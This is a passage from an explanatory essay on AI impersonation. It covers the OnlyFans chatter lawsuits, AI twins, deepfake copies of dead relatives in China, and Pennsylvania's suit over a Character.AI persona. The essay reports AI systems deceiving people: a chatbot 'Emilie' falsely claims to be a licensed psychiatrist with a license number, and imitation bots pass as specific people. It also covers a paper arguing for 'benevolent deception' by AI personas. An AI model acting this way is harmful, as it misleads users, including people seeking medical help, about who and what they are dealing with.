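| Video privacy, against OnlyFans | Failed | Section 230; the terms; no sign that OnlyFans knowingly disclosed anything |
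| Video privacy, against the agencies | Survived | Chatters could see who a fan was and which videos he had bought |

Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, protected OnlyFans only in part. The agencies and their chatters wrote the messages, so subscribers could not sue OnlyFans for carrying them or failing to stop them. But OnlyFans had itself promised authentic connection. In December Judge Slaughter relied on *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024), in which a federal appeals court revived Facebook users' claims that Meta broke its contractual promises about scam advertisements. A company that makes a promise takes on a duty separate from its role as a publisher of other people's words. OnlyFans might have to police chatters to keep its promise, but it could also stop making the promise.

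Getting past Section 230 did not help the subscribers much, because the promises were still hard to enforce. The promise "Direct message with this user" appeared on the subscription page, but the terms of service had an integration clause that made them the entire agreement between OnlyFans and the fan, so the promise was not part of the contract.

The subscribers' other main contract claim was that OnlyFans broke its promise of "reasonable care and skill" by ignoring login data that could have exposed the chatters. Judge Slaughter held that Section 230 did not bar this claim. Tushnet finds that odd because this claim, unlike the misrepresentation claim, would require OnlyFans to monitor its users. The claim then failed under contract law for much the same reason.

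The fraud claim had two weaknesses. First, Rule 9(b) requires plaintiffs in federal court to describe a fraud in detail, and according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part*, the subscribers did not specify which misrepresentations each of them had seen and relied on. Joan, who paid for a fictional grief counselor, could quote "I am a licensed counselor" and show that she paid afterwards. A subscriber would need similar evidence, such as a dated message reading "yes, it's really me" and a $60 payment ten minutes later. Second, even that message would be better evidence against the agency than against OnlyFans, which did not write it.

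The other weakness was that OnlyFans had made what the judge called explicit disclosures about the use of third parties. This reason is less persuasive, because telling fans that third parties may be involved doesn't tell them that a stranger will answer when they write to the creator. The FTC might not accept such a disclosure as a defense, but subscribers can't sue under the FTC Act.

The claim that survived was under the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law written for video rental shops. It forbids a business that supplies videos from knowingly revealing what an identifiable customer has watched. In December the subscribers had argued that the site passed on fans' usernames, but the judge found that an ordinary person couldn't identify someone from a username. In the new complaint they said they had shared their full legal names and photographs of their faces in the chats, and that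 chatters could see these next to a list of the videos each subscriber had requested or viewed. That was enough for the claim against the agencies to continue. An earlier wiretapping claim had failed because the chatters read the messages after they arrived rather than intercepting them on the way.

The agencies therefore face a claim about who read the fans' messages, but for now they face none about the lie that made fans write them. This also gives agencies an incentive to replace their chatters with bots. The Act concerns disclosure to a "person", so an agency that used a bot might argue that no person had seen the messages. The fan would be even more deceived, since he would no longer be talking to a human at all. The agency's argument might fail if the company that supplied the bot could read the chats. No court in the case has had to consider it.

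The subscribers may also try again with two of their contract theories. Hagens Berman lists the case as active, but it is unclear whether they have filed a new complaint or appealed. On June 30, 2026, a federal appeals court revived a separate suit against OnlyFans's operators over automatic renewal fees, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Revives Unfair Renewals Suit Against OnlyFans Operators* (2026).

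The subscribers' briefs contained invented citations. Their law firm, Hagens Berman, had left the drafting to another lawyer, Celeste Boyd, who used ChatGPT, ran out of time to check the result and did not tell her colleagues. Judge Slaughter fined the firm $10,000 and Boyd $3,000, and noticed that the corrected briefs still had errors.

Two men in Illinois, M. Brunner and J. Fry, brought a similar suit but did not get as far. According to The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England*, a federal judge told them they would have to sue in England, where OnlyFans's parent company is based.

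### An AI twin sold as one

A creator can sell automated conversation without deceiving anybody. The streamer and OnlyFans star Amouranth launched a chatbot version of herself outside OnlyFans, under her stage name. Customers reached it through a special link and knew they were talking to an AI. It reportedly made $34,000 on its first day.

First-day sales to a celebrity's fans are weak evidence of lasting demand, but they show that some people will pay for an AI twin that is openly labeled as AI. A court could also use the price of such a twin to help measure what a deceived fan lost, as in Joan's case.

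Even if the twin is honestly labeled as an AI, a fan could still assume that Amouranth reads the conversations or agrees with whatever it tells him about her life.

### Whether recipients can tell

Labels would matter less if people could recognize an AI for themselves. Fry says he grew suspicious when messages contradicted each other and contained errors, according to 404 Media's *OnlyFans sued after two guys realized they might not actually be talking*. Such inconsistencies and errors might reveal a team of chatters working in shifts, but they don't prove who was typing, and a model with access to the whole conversation might make fewer of them.

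People are not good at telling AI from humans in general. In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to work out who is human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites two such experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In the earlier one, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, compared with 66% for real people. In the later one, they took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it had instructions to play a persona. In an online game run by Daniel Jannai and colleagues, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. They guessed right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time with bots. All these models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

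An OnlyFans chatter has to pass for a particular person, which is harder than passing for human. Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test this kind of impersonation. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who use false names. One is someone the judge knows, and the other tries to imitate that person. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the judge then says which player is the real acquaintance.

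The researchers first tested only humans. Ten groups of three friends played 30 games, and the judges picked the right friend in 17, hardly better than a coin toss. The judges were also overconfident. Those who guessed wrong rated their confidence at 72% on average.

Next, the team built an AI to imitate Wellyanto. They gave it 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a short autobiography, personality test results and notes on his writing style. Before each reply, the system searched the messages for relevant passages and passed them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. The system then waited briefly and simulated typing the answer at 40 words a minute. Twenty of Wellyanto's friends, who had known him for more than six years on average, played without knowing that an AI was involved.

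In the first round, one friend imitated Wellyanto, the AI took Wellyanto's place, and another friend judged which was the real Wellyanto. Neither was, and the judge chose the AI in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, each friend chatted with both the AI and the real Wellyanto, and chose the real one in 13 of 20.

There were too few games to show whether the AI imitates Wellyanto better than his friends do, or less well than he does himself. If every judge had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would have happened 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7, 26%. For either result to pass the usual 5% threshold, judges would have had to choose the AI in at least 9 of the 10 games, or the real Wellyanto in at least 15 of the 20.

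The results also don't show that friends can't tell the difference. The 13 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, so Wellyanto's friends may be quite good at spotting him. The last round was also unfair in some ways, because Wellyanto was answering two chats at once while each copy of the AI answered one, and the judges had already read the AI's messages in the first round.

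The friends' comments are more informative than the score. One complained of too many emojis, and another that the AI had used "Yo bruh" three times in the same way. A third pointed out that Wellyanto saves "let's gooooo" for the end of a conversation. When a player insulted the AI, it didn't push back, though the real Wellyanto would have. The AI brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no obvious reason, while Wellyanto mentioned a bachelor party in New Orleans that he and the judge had both attended. Even so, when the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, and nobody measured how often people suspect an AI when there isn't one.

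A fan is in a much weaker position than these friends to spot an imitation, because he has never met the creator and knows her mostly through her posts, which an agency can copy. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a similar study, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The players in their own game also knew that somebody was lying to them, while a fan pays on the assumption that nobody is lying to him.

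A fan also can't easily test whether he is talking to the creator. The researchers banned questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game too easy. On OnlyFans, that question would be nearly useless because a chatter or bot can look up the answer in the fan's message history.

### Twins that answer for colleagues

Outside pornography, an AI twin could answer a colleague's question while its owner is asleep, or attend a meeting on her behalf. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) proposes that such a twin should represent a person but never impersonate her or act in her name. By that standard, the twin fails if a colleague mistakes it for her. In the Personal Imitation Game, the same mistake is a win for the machine, and an agency that secretly runs a bot would make money from it.

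Their reason concerns trust. Suppose Maya's twin tells a coworker that Maya dislikes the new logo, and this surprises him. The twin may have a poor picture of her taste, the coworker may have known it less well than he thought, or the model may have made the opinion up. He can't tell which from the message, and unless he asks Maya, he can't learn from experience when the twin is reliable.

This is a problem because it is easier to imitate how someone sounds than how they think. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work by Tianyi Peng and others, who built each twin from more than 500 answers a person had given about themselves. Across 19 studies, the twins' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they copied, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A twin's manner also depends on the messages it draws on. An early version of Wellyanto's twin that used only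 his family chats was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty.

Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that a twin should show whether an answer comes from something Maya wrote or is a guess at her view, link to any source document, and give the coworker an easy way to ask Maya herself. These ideas come from design discussions, and nobody has tested them on real colleagues yet. They seem sensible for an office, where everyone would rather avoid a mix-up. They offer less to an OnlyFans fan, because the agency makes money from the confusion.

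Maya is a designer in *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) whose twin drafts her email and eventually attends minor meetings as her. The paper names several gaps that arise when a twin acts for someone. Suppose the twin writes to a client, "Friday works, and the draft looks great." The source gap is that the client doesn't know whether Maya wrote this, the twin wrote it, or the twin drafted it and she approved it. The authorization gap is that Maya had allowed the twin to arrange meetings, but it has now agreed to a deadline she would have questioned. The interpretation gap is that the client takes the friendly tone as Maya's opinion of the draft, when she had serious doubts about it.

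Bonagiri and colleagues recommend labeling any message that a twin has produced or substantially shaped, which would close the source gap. The client still wouldn't know whether Maya had authorized the deadline, so they also want separate permissions for different kinds of action, so that access to her calendar doesn't let a twin make commitments, and a log of what the twin did and who approved it. The interpretation gap is the hardest to close, because the better a twin imitates Maya's style, the more naturally people will read its words as hers, even under a label.

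The people who wrote to Maya also have an interest here. Wellyanto's archive contained messages from or to 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to their use in an imitation of him. His team removed names, kept the raw messages on his own device and destroyed the processed archive afterwards. Ordinary users may be less careful. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, and the other person in the conversation is not notified and cannot refuse. Bonagiri and colleagues also warn of "shadow twins", imitations built without the knowledge of the person they represent. Wellyanto's system needed no special hardware or model training, so a determined ex-partner with an old phone could probably build a shadow twin.

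Bonagiri and colleagues add a fourth gap, over liability, in which everyone involved can say that somebody else is responsible. OnlyFans already has a similar gap. Its terms make each purchase a contract between the fan and the creator, and disclaim the company's responsibility for it. The creator may have let an agency run her inbox, and the agency may have bought software from a company that holds its customers responsible for how they use it. A fan who wants a refund would first have to find out whether the creator, the agency or the software wrote to him.

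## Digital copies of people who have died or left

People who have died can't object to an AI copy of themselves, and a former partner may never learn that one exists. Most people who talk to a copy of a dead relative know that the relative is dead, but in a few cases reported from China, a family used the copy to hide the death from an elderly parent. These cases are harder to judge than those of a fake counselor or an OnlyFans chatter, because the families were lying to someone they loved and wanted to protect.

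### A mother in Shandong

The best-documented case concerns a woman of about 80 in Shandong province whose only son died in a car accident. She had a heart condition, and her family feared how the news would affect her. According to NDTV's *Family In China Creates AI Clone To Keep Son Alive*, the dead man's son contacted Zhang Zewei, whose company, Super Brain, makes AI likenesses of the dead. The family gave Zhang photographs, videos and recordings, including samples of the man's dialect.

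The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives the fullest account of what Zhang built. He filmed himself making a video call and used face-swapping and voice-cloning software to replace his own face and voice with the dead man's. He also imitated the man's pauses and the way he said "mom". The mother believed her son had moved to another province for work. She told him she missed him and asked when he would come home. Zhang, speaking as her son, promised to come back and look after her. Zhang says that she has since died and that the family allowed him to publish the story.

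Zhang therefore did the talking himself, using a face and voice generated by AI. He was doing much the same job as an OnlyFans chatter, but AI made his impersonation far more convincing.

The evidence for this account is thin. The reports quote the mother's on-screen words but include no interviews with her or her relatives, and nearly all of the story comes from Zhang, who sells the service. CGTN says that he first posted the video in July 2023 and that the call took place more than a year after the death. Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, dated the death to "last year" and wrote as if the calls were still going on. CGTN and NDTV both mention daily calls, but Zhang himself describes only one.

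Zhang appears in at least one other story like this, though it may be the same story retold. Sixth Tone reported that a man named Yang paid him about 10,000 yuan ($1,387) to pose as Yang's dead uncle on a video call to Yang's grandmother. Yang told him to say little more than hello, in case she grew suspicious. According to China Daily, Zhang's first client was a friend whose father had died in an accident, and Zhang made a chatbot to talk to the friend's grandmother and prepare her for the loss. The purpose there was different, because a family preparing someone for bad news means to tell her eventually.

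Lu's *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* describes a case that did not involve Zhang. A man named Sun used his dead father's face to appear on screen to his 91-year-old grandmother, who believed that her son was in the hospital. The South China Morning Post added that the disguise became Sun's own way of saying goodbye, and that his video about it had 5 million views. One commenter suggested that the grandmother might know what had happened and simply want comfort, but nobody could check without revealing that her son was dead.

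### Copies for people who know

Super Brain has made avatars for more than 1,000 bereaved families since 2023, charging from 1,000 to 10,000 yuan, according to City News Service. Most customers for such avatars appear to know about the death.

Some people build the copy themselves. *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解* (黄, 2026) describes the case of Xue Hanlin, who studies AI at Peking University and was 21 when his father died of a heart attack at 43. Five years later, one night in March 2026, Xue made a copy of him in a little over three hours, nearly two of which he spent exporting their chat history from the messaging app WeChat. He loaded more than 3,000 messages into a companion program he had already written, added a cloned voice, and taught the program to break up its replies, which it had been sending in one long block. At about five in the morning he asked it, "What are you up to, Dad?" He later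 got his father's phone from his mother, hoping more data would make the copy more complete. But he did not talk to it again in the three months or so after the night he made it.

Other users keep going back. A man with an avatar of his late mother told NPR (2024) that "Whether she is alive or dead does not matter", because he could find her and talk to her whenever he thought of her. He knew she had died, but had decided that it made less difference than other people thought.

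A copy can mislead even people who know the person is dead. Fortune (2026) interviewed Lee, a 28-year-old South Korean who hired the company Vaice to make a short video of his late grandfather speaking to Lee's father. Lee wrote the script, which contained what he wanted to tell his father. In the video, the grandfather calls Lee's father "my most precious son" and apologizes for making him do farm work as a child and for opposing his choice to become a hairstylist. The father said he wouldn't watch it, but then did, and cried.

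The video is a touching and honest gift from a son, but it is worth very little as an apology, because the grandfather may have died thinking that hairdressing was a poor career. The father can take the words as Lee's if he knows who wrote them, but if he half believes that the grandfather would have said them, the video has changed his memory of his own father without any evidence.

A copy can also hurt relatives who never asked for it. In April 2024, the father of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer who died by suicide in 2016, demanded the removal of AI videos of his son. CGTN reports that in one of them, the AI copy of Qiao told fans and his parents that he was "not really gone".

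### Copies of former partners

In March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in Shanghai, released Colleague Skill, a program that imitates a coworker from old messages and documents. He meant it as satire about companies replacing their staff with AI, but some people used it in earnest. Zhou then adapted it into Ex-Partner Skill. According to longform.social's *AI clones* (2026), the user uploads photos, social media posts and chat logs, and the chatbot answers with the former partner's catchphrases and memories of places the couple went together. Many of the original versions disappeared from public view in China after pressure from regulators, but copies reportedly still circulate among developers, and some people use them to imitate the dead.

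Defenders of chatbots built from a former partner's messages say that they are private and help people recover, much like writing about the partner in a diary. The comparison fits the user's own memories better than it fits the partner's messages. She wrote those to one person for one purpose, and the chatbot now uses them to produce new sentences in her voice that she can't see or correct. The column likens this to revenge porn, where somebody reuses material that both people once made willingly. That is too harsh if the user never shows the chatbot to anyone. But a user could make it say sexual things, or forward its messages as real ones, and the partner would have no warning.

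Character.AI bans chatbots based on private individuals who have not given permission. Some of its users have made copies of their former partners anyway.

| Copy | Who is deceived | Who agreed | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son in Shandong | His mother | The family, according to Zhang, but not his mother | The mother, and relatives who have to keep up the lie |
| Xue's father | Nobody | Xue; his mother handed over the phone | Xue, if the copy makes his grief worse, and anyone whose private messages are on the phone |
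| Lee's grandfather | Possibly Lee's father, about what the grandfather felt | Lee | Lee's father |
| Qiao Renliang | Probably nobody | Not his family | His parents |
| A former partner | Nobody, unless the user passes the messages off as real | Only the user | The partner, and a user who can't let go |

None of the reports mentions anyone agreeing before death to be copied. Zhang told AFP, in a report carried by The Vibes, that his firm always works with the family's consent. In Shandong, that meant the consent of everyone except the dead man's mother, who surely had one of the best claims to be asked.

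### The case for a kind lie

*Beyond Authenticity*, a 2026 position paper on families who live far apart, defends this sort of deception. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that families often value care and steady contact more than accuracy, and that an AI persona could act as a kind of diplomat between relatives. They made a talking avatar of the lead author. Five researchers who had lived far from their own families each spent about half an hour talking to it as a stand-in for a family member and then discussing the experience.

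One participant wanted the persona to "report good news and hide bad news" so that parents would not worry. Some participants would have hidden that it was artificial if the truth might upset a relative. They saw this as care, and the paper connects their view to earlier work on "benevolent deception", the idea that withholding information can protect someone without manipulating them.

One can make the same argument for the family in Shandong. The mother was old and ill, and could have done little with the truth. Her relatives knew her far better than any outsider. If Zhang's account is right, she spent part of her last years having affectionate conversations with a son she believed was alive. Chinese families also hid deaths from frail parents long before they could use AI to do it.

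But Li and colleagues' participants would probably not have approved. They were happy to let a persona handle small talk, but hesitated to use one for conflict or serious family matters, and they questioned whether personas should be used in grief at all. Some liked the persona's small flaws, which reminded them that it was artificial. One disliked hearing it say "things I wouldn't say", and participants felt the real person would still be responsible for what it said. A living son who has sent a persona to chat with his mother can call her the next day and correct it, but a dead man can't take responsibility for his persona's promise to come home.

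The participants also imagined the arrangement mostly from the point of view of the person sending the persona. No elderly parents took part, so the study can't show whether parents want this kind of protection.

### What the mother loses

The mother in Shandong had no chance to mourn or to sit with others who had loved the same man, and her relatives had to hide their grief around her. When Zhang called Yang's grandmother, Yang's mother and other relatives stayed away because they were afraid of breaking down, so the lie separated them from the person they were trying to comfort.

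The digital copy didn't spare the mother from worry either. Thinking it was her son, she asked whether he was eating and sleeping properly, and said she was worried about him being so far away. A son who calls but never visits, even when his mother is old and ill, may also seem not to care much about her. The family had replaced the grief of learning he was dead with a smaller sorrow that had no end.

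She might also make decisions based on the calls, such as turning down a room in her niece's house because she thinks her son will need somewhere to stay at New Year, or leaving him her apartment and savings. Her relatives would have to let her go ahead or find a way to stop her, so hiding the death can easily lead them to take over her decisions. Whoever inherits instead of her son may also be one of the people who arranged the calls.

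AI makes the old lie harder to see through. When a family simply says that a son is busy, his silence is a clue. His mother can keep asking to speak to him if she wants the truth, or stop asking if she would rather not know. A convincing video call takes away that choice by answering her doubts with false evidence.

A kind lie is easiest to defend when it is temporary. Keeping bad news from a woman for two weeks after heart surgery, then telling her with a doctor in the house, protects her at a dangerous time. A lie that lasts the rest of her life needs a much better reason, such as her having said, while she was well, that she would never want to know.

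A long deception also depends on whoever supplies the copy. In Shandong, Zhang had to be willing to keep playing the son, while users of AI personas depend on a company. On July 15, 2026, China's two most popular AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed the feature that let people make their own personas. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) says that users had ten days' notice and that some went online to mourn personas they had modeled on dead relatives. Qwen's personas ended that day, while Doubao gave users three months to move their data to a sister app before deleting everything, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

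Those users could at least read the notice. A company can't warn a mother who thinks the persona is her son. Her family would have to invent a reason for his disappearance or tell her that he died years ago and that they had been lying to her since.

### Evidence on grief

There is very little research on whether talking to a copy helps bereaved people. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *和已故的人“再说一次话”* (2026), describes a University of Colorado Boulder study with 16 participants. The study's senior author, Jed Brubaker, said it was, as far as his team knew, the first empirical study of how people experience AI ghosts.

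The participants were between 22 and 50 years old, and all had lost someone. Over Zoom, each told a researcher about the dead person's life, character and way of speaking, while a second researcher entered the details into a language model. The participant then spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions, one that spoke as the dead person and one that described them in the third person. A facilitator was present in case anyone became upset.

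Almost all of the 16 participants preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. They forgave invented facts but disliked a wrong word or a formal tone, because the person they knew would never have talked like that. One young woman said that talking to her grandmother's copy had given her a sense of closure. All 16 would use the technology again, though nearly all had worries about it. Jack Manning, the doctoral candidate who led the study, said he had expected participants to find it creepy and had been completely wrong.

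These results show that people can enjoy a supervised first meeting, but not whether it helps them grieve. The study did not follow participants over months or compare them with people who had no copy to talk to. It was also too small to rule out serious harm. Even if the conversations badly hurt one bereaved person in 20, there would be a 44% chance that nobody in a group of 16 was hurt. The researchers were most concerned about people in acute grief who use such a system alone. Nobody yet knows whether repeated reunions ease or worsen prolonged grief disorder, a condition in which intense grief does not fade.

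Participants' tolerance of invented facts is itself worrying, because it suggests that a copy that sounds like the person can tell a family about events that never happened and still keep their trust.

Every participant knew that the person was dead, so the study provides almost no evidence about the mother in Shandong. Zhang told China Daily that the technology can relieve prolonged grief and give people closure, but he was selling it, and even he doubted how deep the connection could be. In *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, Huang warns of emotional dependence and damage to human dignity, but the argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

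### Rules on labels and consent

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. Article 13 barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final rules, in force since July 15, 2026, omit that ban and forbid virtual relatives only for minors. Under Article 15 of the final text, which City-Yuwa translated into Japanese, providers should guide elderly users, warn them of risks and answer their requests for help.

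The change seems sensible, because the draft would have stopped a widow from talking to a copy of her husband even if she knew it was a copy. The final rules address deception separately in Article 18, which requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI. A provider that followed this rule could not let a mother go on believing that she was talking to her son. Article 20 requires providers to give notice before closing a service, but doesn't say how much. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, and up to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

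These rules may not cover what Zhang did, because they apply to AI services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking, and a man did the thinking in his call. China's older rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, fit face-swapping better and include labeling requirements. But they govern internet information services, and a private call made for one family may not count as one.

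A second draft, published in April 2026, would fit this case better. The lawyer Xiangxiang Ma points out in *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) that it covers "digital virtual humans", including those that a real person controls. It would require a prominent "digital human" label, according to Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026). The call could hardly have worked with that label on the screen. The rules were still a draft in August 2026, when the law professor Chen Bing urged the government to put them into effect soon in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*.

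Chen adds that the draft forbids modeling a particular person's face or voice without that person's consent. CGTN mentions a provision against infringing the privacy of the dead without their relatives' knowledge. That could help Qiao's father, but it would do less for the mother in Shandong, because most of the relatives knew and were deceiving her.

Former partners are alive and could refuse, but the draft might not cover a text-only chatbot, because it defines a digital human as something that simulates a person's appearance. The July rules cover services offered to the public, so they probably don't apply to somebody who runs Ex-Partner Skill on a laptop at home. Foreign disclosure laws wouldn't help a former partner either. Since August 2, 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose that their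 products aren't human, and California has a similar rule for companion chatbots. Both rules protect the user, who in this case already knows the chatbot isn't human.

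## Character.AI: a chatbot that said it was a licensed psychiatrist

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practicing medicine without a license. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, it was the first action of its kind that a governor had announced. Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to invented characters. One of them told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave him a license number, although Character.AI says it reminds users in every chat that the character is not a real person. The lawsuit tests the assumption behind disclosure laws that people who know they are talking to software will not be badly misled by it.

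### The conversation with Emilie

Users invent the characters on Character.AI, and a language model generates what the characters say. The site has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The basic service is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription mainly buys shorter waits.

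The investigator opened a free account from Harrisburg, using his government email address, and created a character of his own to talk through. He searched for "psychiatry", found many characters, and picked one called Emilie. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor."

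Emilie also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years, and to be fully registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave the number PS306189. The board alleges that this is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

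This could happen without anybody at the company planning it. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. If a user asks a character described as a doctor of psychiatry whether she is licensed, "yes" is a likely answer. If the user then asks for her license number, a likely answer is something that looks like one. The model can generate both answers without checking a register of doctors.

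By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The complaint describes Emilie claiming credentials in only one conversation, the investigator's, although the law firm Cooley writes as though it made those claims throughout the interactions. The complaint doesn't define an interaction. If each message counts as one and a typical visitor sends 50, the total would come from about 910 people. Some of them surely asked Emilie about its qualifications, but nobody has published how many did or what it told them.

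### Why the state used medical licensing law

The board would have had a weak fraud case. Its investigator was checking the chatbot, so he did not rely on its claims, and he paid nothing for his account. The complaint does not name any patient who took Emilie's advice, or claim that anyone at Character Technologies knew about the license number.

None of this matters much under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine, "purport to practice" it, or "hold forth as authorized" to do so, whether through a title such as "physician" or otherwise. The board can ask a court to order a stop to a violation without showing "that any person is individually injured", and the court must issue the order if it finds a violation. Cooley thinks this sets a low bar, because a company could break the law without delivering any care.

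Such a rule is reasonable because patients usually can't judge a doctor's competence, and some would die before they could sue. Licensing is meant to keep unqualified people away from patients, so it would make little sense for the board to wait for an injury. But the suit seeks only an order to stop, so a user who had paid for a subscription because of Emilie would get nothing from it and would have to bring her own claim.

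Kentucky has taken a different route. According to the legal blog Health Law Advisor, the state sued Character Technologies in January 2026, mainly under consumer protection and privacy law, alleging that its chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed children to sexual conduct. Those allegations are far more serious than a chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist, but they will probably be harder to prove because that claim is recorded in a chat log.

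Pennsylvania's case has a weak point too. The Act applies to a "person", which Emilie isn't, and Character Technologies never described itself as a doctor. The board argues that the company practices medicine by "allowing" a character that presents itself as a doctor to talk to the public. A landlord who rents an office to a fake doctor is not usually practicing medicine, but the company did more than a landlord does, because its own model generated the claims about Philadelphia and the license. The user who created Emilie may have contributed little more than the seven-word description. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) treats a platform's responsibility for user-created personas as an open question, and the Pennsylvania court may have to answer it.

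### The company's defense

Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit, but a spokesperson told NPR that its characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that the company pointed to "prominent disclaimers in every chat" that tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction. The company said it also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

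According to the law firm Dechert's summary, part of the argument is that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a strong answer to a fraud claim, but it is weaker here because the passages of the Act that the board quotes do not mention reliance.

The fiction argument is better aimed at the words "hold forth". An actor who plays a psychiatrist on television and reads out a license number is not holding himself out as a doctor. The line "You are her patient" looks like a stage direction, and the company can point out that the investigator was playing a character too. But a viewer can't tell a television actor that he feels empty and be offered an assessment. Emilie's questions would have been the same if the investigator had really been ill, and someone who was ill might have found Emilie by searching for "psychiatry"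 to get help.

Character Technologies may also argue that the First Amendment protects what its characters say. It did so in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. In a motion quoted by Futurism, the company warned that the suit would restrict "the public's right to receive protected speech". On May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the mother dropped the case for good on October 15, so the court never returned to the speech question.

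That ruling gives Pennsylvania only limited help, because a missing age check is clearly a defect in an app, while a false claim to be a doctor consists entirely of words. The Supreme Court has protected some lies about credentials, striking down a law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The main opinion treated lies told to obtain money or some other benefit differently, and noted that the government may forbid people to impersonate its officials. A state could argue that a false claim to hold a medical license belongs with those exceptions, because patients act on it.

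Section 230 is another possible defense, although Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* reports that the company's motion in *Garcia* did not explicitly cite it. The law might protect the company from a claim about Emilie's description, which came from a user. But the board's best evidence is the license number, which came from the company's model.

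By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in the Pennsylvania case. Character.AI had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on October 12. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the platform, which is to keep running, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and certain other assets. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a Delaware court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

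Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but there is an exception for governments enforcing their regulations. A bigger complication is that Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale can protect the buyer from the old company's debts, but it can't give the buyer permission to practice medicine. If Emilie or a similar character is still on the site next year, the board could presumably sue the new owner, though it might have to start again.

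The bankruptcy also exposed a difference between Emilie and a psychiatrist, who has a legal duty to keep a patient's secrets. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states, including Pennsylvania, and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to protect Character.AI users' private data. Maryland's attorney general complained that the company was offering children's most sensitive conversations to the highest bidder.

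### Tests of other chatbots

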